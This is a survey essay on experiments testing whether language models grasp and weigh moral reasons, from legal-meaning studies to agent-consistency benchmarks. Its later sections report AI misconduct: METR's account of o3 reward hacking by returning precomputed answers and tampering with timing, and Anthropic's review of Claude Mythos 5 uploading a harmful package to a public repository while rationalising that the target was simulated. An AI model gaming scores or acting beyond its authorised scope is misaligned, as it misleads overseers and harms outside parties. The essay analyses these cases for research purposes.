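A court had to decide whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline in a family's garden. Kevin Newsom, an American federal judge, asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". He reasoned that models learn from so much text that their answers should reflect how people use the word.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this reasoning on 138 insurance disputes that 1,338 people had already judged in an earlier study. They put each dispute to 14 open models and GPT-4 in nine ways, for example by asking "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", or by asking whether the man was *not* covered. Small changes like these could reverse a model's answer, and the models' judgements correlated at best moderately with people's.

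These results probably differ from those of the restaurant experiments for several reasons. Half the restaurant cases are easy, because wording and purpose agree, whereas people disagree about many insurance disputes. Nunes and colleagues stated the purpose of each rule and averaged over many runs. The models also differed. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that leading commercial models are less sensitive than smaller ones to how legal questions are framed, though they still occasionally give implausible answers. People are inconsistent too, but hardly anyone would change their answer to a question about a trampoline because it ended in "no or yes" instead of "yes or no".

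Testing only four rules, one at a time, may also make models look more consistent than they are. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared five models on 56 rules for AI systems. Most models tended to read rules broadly, but this varied with the model and the rule. The models read a rule about reducing threats to humanity's existence broadly, while most read a rule about being ethical and avoiding harm narrowly. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compared models' verdicts on a rule alone with their verdicts on the same rule within a full set. The verdicts changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, nearly always becoming more lenient.

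Models acting as appeal judges are biased toward upholding decisions. *Judge AI* (2026) reports that newer models almost always upheld a decision when precedent required it, whether or not the defendant was sympathetic, but were less consistent when precedent required them to overturn it. Real appeal courts uphold the great majority of decisions, so a model could produce the first result by defaulting to the most common outcome, without following the precedent.

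## Experiments on recognising and weighing moral reasons

The restaurant in the last experiments had one rule, and the experimenters stated its purpose. A moral problem usually contains several conflicting reasons and many irrelevant facts, and whoever judges it has to pick out the reasons and weigh them. The easiest way to check whether a language model can do this is to ask people what they think of its answers.

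### How people rate models' moral advice

In 2000, Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version of the Turing test. They argued that a machine is morally competent only if its moral judgements are indistinguishable from human ones. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried a version on GPT-4. They asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing who had written them, and the raters found GPT-4's more rational, trustworthy and intelligent than the human ones. But the human evaluations came from undergraduates. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, also argues that the raters were responding to style.

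Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) set a harder test for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They compared its advice on 50 dilemmas with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral dilemmas in the *New York Times*. According to Scientific American, 900 raters found the model's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that nuance was the only quality on which neither came out ahead. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a similar comparison in which the researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a sample, so that differences in style would matter less.

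People's opinion of an answer also depends on who they think wrote it. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), which has a co-author at Google DeepMind, collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models. The models were about four years old when the study appeared. Another 153 people guessed the source of each answer and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly 64% of the time for the older model and 71% for the newer one. In the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, they agreed with the newer model more than with people. Yet overall they agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, whoever had written them. Their guesses about the source depended on features such as length, typos and the use of "I".

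All these ratings measure moral performance, not moral competence. Preference tuning trains models to write text that people rate highly, so good ratings don't solve the facsimile problem.

### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

Kilov and colleagues, who had criticised existing tests for pointing out the morally important features, built one that doesn't. They divided moral competence into five tasks:

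- picking out the morally relevant features of a case
- giving each feature a weight, so that the weights add up to 100
- saying why each feature matters
- combining the reasons into an overall judgement
- saying what further information would help

They gave these tasks to six models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. In the first experiment, the models and ordinary people answered questions about 12 cases from published collections, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. No model's answers did worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and four models did better at picking out the relevant features.

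The second experiment used 12 new cases that avoided morally loaded words such as "steal" and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. This time, three of the six models did worse than people at picking out what mattered, and two of those three also did worse at weighing it. The models did about as well as people at explaining why the features mattered and at reaching a conclusion.

The researchers call the reversal striking, but the differences are modest. They report each model's standing as a coefficient β, with the human answers at zero, which one can convert into the chance that a rater prefers the model's answer:

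chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of beating the human answer at identifying relevant features fell from 53% (β = 0.14) in the first experiment to 41% (β = −0.35) in the second. GPT-4o had a 58% chance in the first experiment and no detectable advantage or disadvantage in the second.

The comparison also favoured the human answers, because the researchers chose the best of several for each case but used the first answer that each model gave. Different people answered the second set of cases, so the reversal could partly reflect better human answers. The judges were again members of the public. In the second experiment, they also judged answers by professional moral philosophers, which did no better than those of the other people. Perhaps philosophers are no better at this than anyone else, or perhaps the judges couldn't recognise a better answer. If they couldn't, their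 verdicts on the models are less informative too.

### Marking the working

Experts can write down in advance what a good answer should contain, which makes the evaluation depend less on public taste. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy, about two thirds of whom had doctorates, to do this for 1,000 cases. In one case, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal and the user wonders whether to force it down. In another, an AI research agent could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. The experts wrote 23,018 criteria, each with a weight from −3 (a critical fault) to +3 (critically important). The researchers then used a language model to check whether each answer met each criterion.

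The researchers mainly marked the "thinking traces" (the working notes a model writes before it answers) of 14 models from 2025. On average, the notes satisfied 81.1% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those on logical process. (The paper's text gives 77.5% and 41.5%, which don't match its figures for the individual models.) "Logical process" means explaining how competing considerations bear on each other and justifying the trade-off between them, so it is the part of the benchmark closest to weighing reasons.

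The gap probably exaggerates the difference between the two skills. A model can satisfy a criterion about avoiding harm by leaving something out, but it can satisfy one about trade-offs only by writing the trade-off down. The length of the notes also matters. In several model families, the smallest model scored best, and Chiu and colleagues suggest that larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

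When developers kept a model's full notes private, the researchers usually had to score a summary instead. This may explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest score of all on logical process (26.9%) but came first when Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, scored the final answers of 13 models, many of them newer.

The benchmark also includes 150 cases in which a model must reason according to a particular moral theory. Models did best with Kant's ethics of duty (65.9) and Bentham's utilitarianism (64.8), and worst with David Gauthier's theory of morality as a bargain between self-interested people (56.7). Chiu and colleagues suggest that this may be because the first two are more common in academic writing. If so, the models' performance depends partly on how often their training text applies a theory, although a philosophy student would also do better with the theories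 she had read most about.

### The reply from Zhu and Lazar

Lazar was also one of Kilov's co-authors, but the new paper is much more optimistic. Its main objection is that the tasks differed, because the philosophers listed everything a good answer might mention while the models wrote an answer. A model might discuss only the considerations that matter most, as an adviser might, and still know about the others.

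Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write the marking criteria themselves. For 100 cases, a language model judged whether the moral point of each of the philosophers' criteria also appeared in the tested model's list.

| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's list | Score of the model's open answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
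| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The top three rows support the complaint. If a model leaves a consideration out of its answer, that is poor evidence that the model doesn't know about it.

The bottom row is a problem for the optimistic conclusion. Llama 3.2 3B, a 2024 model with about three billion parameters, is small enough to run on a phone, yet its list captured nearly as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Llama 3.1 8B captured more. But the right-hand column shows that the small models' scores fall by about 25 to 33 points when they have to write an answer, while the frontier models' scores fall by about 12 to 20. This suggests that listing considerations is a small part of moral reasoning, rather than that the small models are close to the frontier in it.

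A generic list of considerations could score well without much thought. Suppose a student faces an exam question about Dan's broken promise to his sister and writes down "trust, harm, honesty, autonomy, family duties, long-term consequences, other people's perspectives". She will match many of the examiner's points, and would match many on a different question too. She loses no marks for irrelevant items and never has to say which consideration matters most. The score uses the philosophers' weights, so it doesn't test her own. Researchers could check how much of the models' success comes from generic lists by marking a list written for one case against the criteria for another.

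In 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only the models listed and 2,542 that only the philosophers listed. But 2,559 of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting both sides fairly, which would suit almost any dilemma. The philosophers more often added effects on careers or institutions. Still, some of the models' additions had real moral content. They raised deception or manipulation 185 times where the philosophers hadn't, compared with 23 times the other way round.

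Zhu and Lazar also criticise the philosophers' criteria. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, without tying it to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against this instruction, a second model reviewed the proposed changes, and 5,043 criteria (44%) were rewritten. The tested models' average score then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

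Some of the original criteria clearly required too much at once, such as that a solution be both "suitable and humane". But a more general criterion is easier for both good and bad answers to meet. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, another very small model, scored 89.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2. The gap between the best and worst of the 13 models shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6. When nearly every model does well, the scores are little evidence of which ones understand the subject.

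The original benchmark includes a rough human comparison. Chiu and colleagues had experts write about 500 words of high-quality reasoning on each of 30 cases. These texts scored 0.53 on average, and a second set that argued for the opposite conclusions scored 0.55. If these figures are on the same scale as the models' scores, the frontier models, at 68 to 72 out of 100, scored higher than the experts. That would be a reason to doubt that the models reason badly, but an equally good reason to doubt the scale, since longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion.

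So neither the low scores on MoReBench nor the high scores after the correction show whether models are good at moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar concede part of this. They write that writing rubrics demonstrates knowledge, but that organising this knowledge into a reasonable answer is a different task. They add that a model could do well on their test and still fail where it has to work out for itself what matters.

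### A bad smell and a misplaced word

If a model weighs moral reasons, its verdict shouldn't change when irrelevant details are added. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* by putting short texts before moral questions. The texts were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, describing, for example, a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul odour. The main experiments used GPT-4.1, from 2025, and three models with only three or four billion parameters each (Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3).

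In ambiguous cases, the texts shifted the probability of choosing an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Even in easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts reduced Llama's probability of choosing the right action by 30 points compared with no added text. But the reduction was at most 9 points compared with a neutral text, so most of it came from adding any text at all. The texts' emotional tone had a much larger effect when the models judged other people's conduct. Gemma's probability of answering "It's wrong" was 53 points higher with unpleasant texts than with neutral ones.

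Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and neither did letting Qwen3 reason before answering. In one case, Qwen3 wrote that the user might be in a bad mood because of an untidy roommate, and considered what such a person would probably do. Qwen3 seems to have predicted someone's behaviour instead of making the moral judgement it was asked for, which is the mistake one would expect from a model that has only learned how people act.

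The effects were consistently smaller in GPT-4.1, the one large model, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better still. People are affected too. Shaw and colleagues cite older experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. But Shaw and colleagues didn't test people, and the older experiments measured helping, not moral judgement, so it's unclear whether the models are worse than people.

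The rewording experiment by Schröder and colleagues, in which someone shaves an elder's beard instead of shaming him, found the opposite fault. There the changes did matter morally, and models barely reacted. On a scale from −4 to 4, the average rating moved like this:

| Who rated the scenarios | Average change after rewording |
| --- | --- |
| People (374) | 2.20 |
| Centaur, a Llama model tuned on human answers in psychology experiments | 1.25 |
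| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 |

People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.6) and disapproved when the prisoners were "rightfully" convicted (−1.35). GPT-4o-mini rated the two versions 3.86 and 3.81. The instructions had warned that strange wording was not an error, so correcting a supposed typo would not justify the model's rating. Its ratings did sometimes change with the wording. When traps for stray cats became traps for rats, its rating rose from −3.96 to −1.59, though people's ratings rose further and became positive.

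The two studies used different models, none of them among today's best, and neither tested both kinds of change on the same model. They therefore don't show that any one model has both faults, which would suggest that it responds to the wrong things.

### Human biases, only stronger

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions, which implies that people have the same biases in a weaker form. Zhu and Lazar list this finding among the main sceptical results.

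People are more willing to sacrifice one person for five by pressing a button than by pushing someone with their own hands. Garcia and colleagues measured this difference in people and in two GPT-3.5 models. As a multiple of the typical spread in the answers, it was 0.69 for people, 2.23 for the older model and 12.11 for the newer one. The last figure is so large partly because repeated runs of one model vary much less than answers from different people. This makes the spread tiny, so the figure reflects the model's uniformity as well as its bias.

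Language models also exaggerate when predicting ordinary moral ratings. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared predictions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with the ratings of 940 people. The predictions correlated highly with people's ratings but clearly differed from them in 52 of 60 situations. The models tended to predict better ratings than people gave for good and neutral acts, and worse ratings for bad acts.

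This is a problem for anyone who wants to replace participants in psychology experiments with a model, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model understands moral reasons. Someone who judges lying more harshly than most people do may still know exactly what is wrong with it. The effect of pushing is more troubling if physical contact makes no moral difference, but philosophers disagree about whether it does.

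### Ranking wrongs

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for circular moral judgments in GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast. For example, a model might say that destroying a temple is worse than betraying an ally, that betraying an ally is worse than frightening onlookers, and that frightening onlookers is worse than destroying a temple. It might explain each answer well, but no ranking of the three wrongs fits all the answers, so the model can't have produced them by picking the worse wrong each time. The study is one of the more recent ones here, run between January and April 2026, but it tested the models with reasoning switched off.

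The six sets were in decreasing order of severity, and each contained seven wrongs, such as a physical injury, a betrayal and an act of disrespect to authority. The five models compared every pair in a set, which makes 21 comparisons. Each model saw each set twice, with the order within every pair reversed the second time, giving 60 results in total.

In 36 of the 60, a single ranking loosely fitted the model's choices, meaning that the model never chose the higher-ranked wrong with a probability below 50%. Random choices would rarely fit a ranking. If each of the 21 pairs were decided by a coin toss, only 7! = 5,040 of the 2²¹ = 2,097,152 equally likely patterns would fit one, or about one in 416. But the model chose the higher-ranked wrong with a probability of at least 90% for every pair in only 8 of the 60, and six of those eight came from GPT-5.2.

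Reversing the order of the pairs changed or broke the ranking in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked the physical injury worst of the seven wrongs and the emotional harm sixth, but they swapped places after the reversal. Oh and Demberg had found similar sensitivity to how a question labels its options.

This also weakens the good results. Suppose a model always picks whichever wrong comes first. If the injury comes first in all its pairs, the betrayal in all its remaining pairs, and so on, the model's choices will fit a perfect ranking, which reverses when the order within each pair is swapped. Grok's ranking did almost exactly that. A consistent ranking is therefore necessary for this kind of weighing but doesn't prove it, as Wasson and colleagues also stress.

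When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all 12 results, four of the five models seemed to share a ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much as most people rank them. The researchers call this an artefact, because for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok the average ranking matched none of the individual ones. That may be slightly too harsh. Averaging over both orders is a standard way to cancel a preference for the first option, and what remains could be a real but weak tendency to treat physical harm as worse. Still, the order of two sentences can overturn this tendency, so it is a poor basis for a decision.

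Wasson and colleagues report that people's moral choices have passed tests of this kind, although the order of scenarios influences people too. It is unclear whether order influences models more, and whether models would be more consistent if they could think before answering. The second question matters a lot because developers now expect people to use models that way for hard questions.

### How much of Hills's list the evidence covers

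Most of the six abilities that Hills requires for moral understanding involve moving between reasons and verdicts. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) test this most directly. They took arguments from encyclopedia articles on three moral theories, gave models either the premises or the conclusion, and checked whether the models could supply the rest. One argument starts from the premise that it's reasonable to refuse a machine that guarantees a lifetime of pleasure, and concludes that pleasure isn't the only thing of value.

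Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on a measure where 1 means finding all the expected claims and adding no others. Much of the shortfall came from the format, because models often listed several conclusions where the researchers wanted one, or split one claim into two correct halves. Five newer models scored between 0.65 and 0.68 when each was given the instructions that suited it best. There is no human score for comparison. The models also did about as well without the encyclopedia text, so they may have remembered these famous arguments instead of working them out.

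| Ability on Hills's list | Evidence from these experiments |
| --- | --- |
| Follow another person's explanation | No direct test |
| Explain in one's own words | Plenty of good explanations, but this is also the easiest ability to imitate |
| Get from the reason to the verdict | Fair for familiar cases and arguments |
| Get from a reason to a verdict in a similar case | Mixed, and poor for several older models |
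| Get from the verdict to the reason | Fair when the case makes the reasons obvious, weaker for some models when irrelevant facts surround them |
| Get from a verdict to a reason in a similar case | No direct test |

The fourth row has evidence on both sides. The failures on reworded scenarios count against the models, but all 13 models in the restaurant experiments gave weight to a rule's purpose in new cases. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the field, also cites a study by Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues, who used a fixed procedure to generate new dilemmas. They found that GPT-4 and Claude 2, like people, judged a harm less permissible when it was the means to a good end than when it was a side effect. This is a subtle distinction to apply to new cases, although philosophers have written a great deal about it.

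The third and fourth abilities on the list require weighing whenever reasons conflict, and the evidence for weighing is the thinnest. The models can write that a promise matters and that a stranger's life matters. Some studies of how they settle conflicts between such reasons grade what they write about trade-offs, but the grades depend heavily on length and wording. The other studies find that the models' choices change with the order of the options.

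The last ability would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could tell a model that Dan did nothing wrong when he missed the exam run, and mention the burning car in the middle of a page about his breakfast, the traffic and an argument over parking. They could then change the story so that the car was empty and Dan knew it. A model that picked out the rescue as the reason in the first version, and didn't excuse Dan in the second, would have done something that none of these experiments has tested.

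## Whether moral understanding guides what models do

People can explain why they ought to keep a promise and then break it. Most of the experiments so far asked models for verdicts or explanations, so they don't show whether a model's reasons influence what it does. This question matters more now that developers use models as agents.

### High-minded reasons

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons models give in moral dilemmas with the choices they make. It used a scale from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who asked people about dilemmas and sorted their reasons into six stages. In one dilemma, Heinz can't afford the drug that would save his wife and must decide whether to steal it. The researchers put six dilemmas to 13 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had other language models assign a stage to each of more than 600 answers.

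| Stages | Kind of reason | What someone might say about Heinz | Models' answers | People (rough figures) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | Punishment and self-interest | He would go to prison | 1% | 15% |
| 3 and 4 | Other people's expectations, rules | Stealing is against the law | 13% | 65% |
| 5 and 6 | Abstract principles | A life matters more than property | 86% | 20% |

(The figures for stage 4 conflict. The main results put 10% of answers there, but a chart in the appendix shows such answers from only two of the models, which would make less than 2%.)

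Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism". They suggest that preference tuning taught the models to talk like mature moral reasoners without the reasoning that normally underlies such talk. As evidence, they note that even the smallest model scored above 5 on average, and the average hardly varied between dilemmas, from 5.28 for stealing food to 5.61 for the runaway trolley.

But a high score is weak evidence of imitation. Moral philosophers would probably also score 5 or 6 on every dilemma, and one of the three prompts was an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. The steady average is weak evidence too, because a stage is a very coarse measure. "The patient has a right to know" and "a child's life matters more than a loaf" would both score highly, although they are different reasons for different acts. The models' choices depended on the dilemma: they nearly always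 chose to break the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise cases, and nearly always chose to follow it in a case about whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth.

The evidence that tuning is responsible is also weak. Kasat and colleagues use a coding model as a partial control because it had less moral tuning, and they write that it scored lower than general-purpose models. But by their own averages it scored 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of a general model of similar size from the same family. They acknowledge that Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble what preference tuning rewards, and that the models doing the scoring also went through such tuning.

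Some models gave high-stage reasons for choices the researchers considered low-stage. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B did this most, and two large reasoning models did it least. If a model's reasons don't match its choices, the reasons probably aren't producing the choices.

However, Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices, and a person at any stage can decide the Heinz dilemma either way. One of the study's charts treats breaking the rule as the principled choice, which would count against a model that cited a patient's right to the truth and then told the truth. A model would contradict itself more clearly if it said a promise was binding and then recommended breaking it without mentioning anything that outweighed the promise. Kasat and colleagues propose a better test along these lines, using pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer leads to the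 wrong action.

### Agents that change their minds

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* looks only at what agents do, without scoring their reasons. It placed nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three invented jobs that each end in a single decision:

- An agent that monitors an industrial site notices a chemical leak. It can intervene at once or wait for the legal review that its instructions require.
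- A support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned one down because of the cost.
- An agent at a financial service can answer a customer's question about data policy directly, or send a link to the policy as its instructions prefer.

The researchers regard either choice as defensible, so they didn't mark the models on which one they made. They asked whether a model's choices met four conditions that any settled moral outlook should meet:

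| Condition | What the model has to do | In the case of the upgrade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stability | Choose the same way when only the wording changes | The same story in other words makes no difference |
| Monotonicity | Keep its choice or move in one direction as the stakes rise | It doesn't stop recommending the upgrade at one price and start again at a higher one |
| Decisiveness | Choose the same way almost every time | Repeated runs don't split half and half |
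| Pareto viability | Take an option that everyone concerned prefers and permits | It recommends the upgrade if the customer's supervisory contact asks for it |

Each job came in five wordings and at five levels of stakes. In the upgrade case, the price rose from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. Each model went through every combination 100 times, plus shorter runs in which extra information settled the dilemma. The overall score for a job is

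score = (stability × monotonicity × decisiveness × viability)^¼

where viability is twice the share of correct choices in the settled cases, minus one. This prevents a model from scoring well by being inert. A program that never acted would be perfectly stable, monotonic and decisive, but it would be right in only half of the settled cases. Its viability would therefore be zero, and so would its overall score.

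Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6, and doing well in one job didn't predict doing well in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data policy. For eight of the nine models, changing only the wording could shift how often they acted by more than 50 percentage points. The largest shift was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The largest shifts may exaggerate the problem. Suppose a model stops recommending the upgrade at 20 dollars a month under one wording and at 25 under another. At 22 dollars, the two wordings would produce opposite choices nearly every time, even though they changed the model's cutoff price only slightly. The models usually responded sensibly to the stakes. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and job scored below 0.9 on monotonicity, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the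 lowest price and 2% at the highest. These results are what one would expect if the cost to the customer influenced the decision.

A model can also stick to a commitment when doing so defeats the commitment's purpose. On the data policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always gave the customer a direct answer. It sometimes did so even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead. Openness is valuable largely because it gives people true information that they want, and here the customer would have got inaccurate information they didn't want.

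The study offers two explanations for the instability. Either the models have a settled outlook that other influences obscure, or they have none, because next-token prediction inherently makes a verdict depend on how the question is worded. The second explanation is close to the exclusion claim. The results fit both, and they can't show that next-token prediction is the cause, because all nine models had also had later training. A separate check provides some evidence against the idea that no model has settled dispositions. The researchers ran an older insider-trading scenario at different temperatures, which control how randomly a model chooses each token. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5% of runs at one temperature and 53% at another, but Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every temperature.

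### Cheating with the purpose in view

When a program scores an agent's work, the agent may find a way to get a high score without achieving the task's purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking. In 2016, a program that learned to play a boat-racing game had no way of knowing what a race is, and it went in circles hitting targets for points instead of finishing.

Language models know a great deal about what people want from them. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how o3, an OpenAI model from that year, cheated on tests of programming and AI research. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a program that did a calculation as fast as possible, but it wrote one that found and returned the correct answer the scoring system had already worked out, and interfered with the timing.

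METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks where o3 had cheated, it reliably answered "yes", so it wasn't just giving the answer the question might seem to invite. METR suggests that models may see some tasks as games in which an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

Telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped. METR added various instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. In most runs o3 still proposed to cheat in its first response, so it hadn't just forgotten the instruction during a long task. When the task came with a story about helping scientists whose research had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs, though METR concedes the story was obviously contrived.

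How often this happened depended on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, but it was more than 43 times as common on another set, where the model could see the whole scoring program. On one task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. People who took the same tests could earn money for a high score, and METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did that.

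### A model that talked itself into it

A more serious case comes from 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, examined four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a harmful package to a public software repository.

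Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. At one point it wrote that doing the same thing on the real internet would be unacceptable, but that this probably wasn't the real internet. Anthropic at first took such statements as evidence of what the model believed and concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures. It withdrew that conclusion after several experiments.

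In one test, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in about 1% of its steps. So it could interpret the evidence correctly, but rarely did while pursuing the task.

Another experiment tested whether the model acted on the reason it gave. Anthropic added signs that the surroundings were real and reran the model from a point just before it committed to its plan. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of runs. If it had been going ahead because it took everything for a simulation, the added signs should have made it much more hesitant.

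The result changed when Anthropic added a line stating explicitly that the target was a live machine on the public internet. The model then never continued by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the distinction between real and simulated harm had some effect on what the model did, but it carried on if there was any doubt that the target was real.

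Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when it was reminded, immediately before its next step, which systems it was allowed to touch. It stopped in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model becomes more likely to continue a course of action simply because it has already started.

The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. It became much less likely to proceed when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its surroundings were real, though reruns suggest this was partly luck. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating,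 correctly in this case, that the situation was simulated.

These findings come from a company that studied its own products and relied heavily on language models to classify the transcripts. METR is conducting an independent investigation.

### Ignorance or weakness of will

A model that cheats may have failed to grasp what the task is for, or it may have understood the purpose and not acted on it. The first explanation was plainly true of the boat-racing program, but it fits o3 badly. To cheat as it did, o3 had to work out what the scoring program would check, and it could say afterwards that the user wanted something else.

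Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can knowingly choose the worse course. Socrates held that they can't, so a person who does wrong must have been ignorant of something. Aristotle thought that weakness of will is real but involves an odd sort of knowledge. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he compares weak-willed people to drunks who can recite the verses of Empedocles. They have the words, and perhaps the knowledge too, but the knowledge isn't active at the time. He also compares them to students who have just begun a subject and can string its phrases together without yet understanding them.

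The comparison with drunks suits Mythos 5 quite well. Copies of it that weren't doing the task read the evidence correctly, and it behaved better just after a reminder than a few steps later. People who are halfway through something they shouldn't be doing are often like this, and they tend to find reasons why it doesn't really count, as Mythos 5 did. In an earlier business test, another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, described price-fixing as unethical and then found justifications for it.

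But in people, weakness of will usually involves a desire that overrides their better judgement, and nobody has shown that a model wants anything in that sense. Training could explain the behaviour without assuming such a desire. Reinforcement learning strengthens any cheating that the scoring program missed, while other training teaches the model to describe cheating as wrong. A model trained in both ways can cheat on tasks even though it condemns cheating in conversation.

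Even "weakness" may be too generous a description of o3's behavior. A salesman with a monthly target may know that his customer doesn't need the extended warranty and still sell it without any inner struggle, because he considers the target his job and the customer's needs somebody else's concern. o3 looks more like this salesman, because it proposed to cheat straight away, whatever the instructions said. It may have treated the user's intention as a fact about the situation and not as a reason. If so, it is closer to the amoralist than to the weak-willed manager, and on Dishaw's view its moral understanding would be defective as well.

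The support agent's decision depends on how somebody words the story. When an irrelevant change like this reverses a model's choice, the likelier explanation is that the model doesn't firmly grasp what matters in the case. Weakness doesn't explain the agent's behavior, because a paraphrase offers no temptation, and neither does indifference. So the critics' diagnosis fits some failures much better than others. To tell which kind of failure they are seeing, researchers can ask the model about the purpose separately, as METR did, and then change the evidence or the instructions and see whether its conduct changes, as Anthropic did.

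### Training on reasons

If a model can learn moral reasons and act on them, teaching it the reasons should improve its conduct in new cases more than teaching it the right behaviour alone. Developers have taken a practical interest in this. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, revises the company's description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI wants models to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully meet the new description, and is exploring training that would help them internalise the description's principles.

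How well a model learns moral reasons depends heavily on the examples used to teach it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Such examples also make it hard to teach reasons. If a request is illegal, cruel and dishonest, a model can learn to refuse it because of any one of these features without learning which would have been enough on its own.

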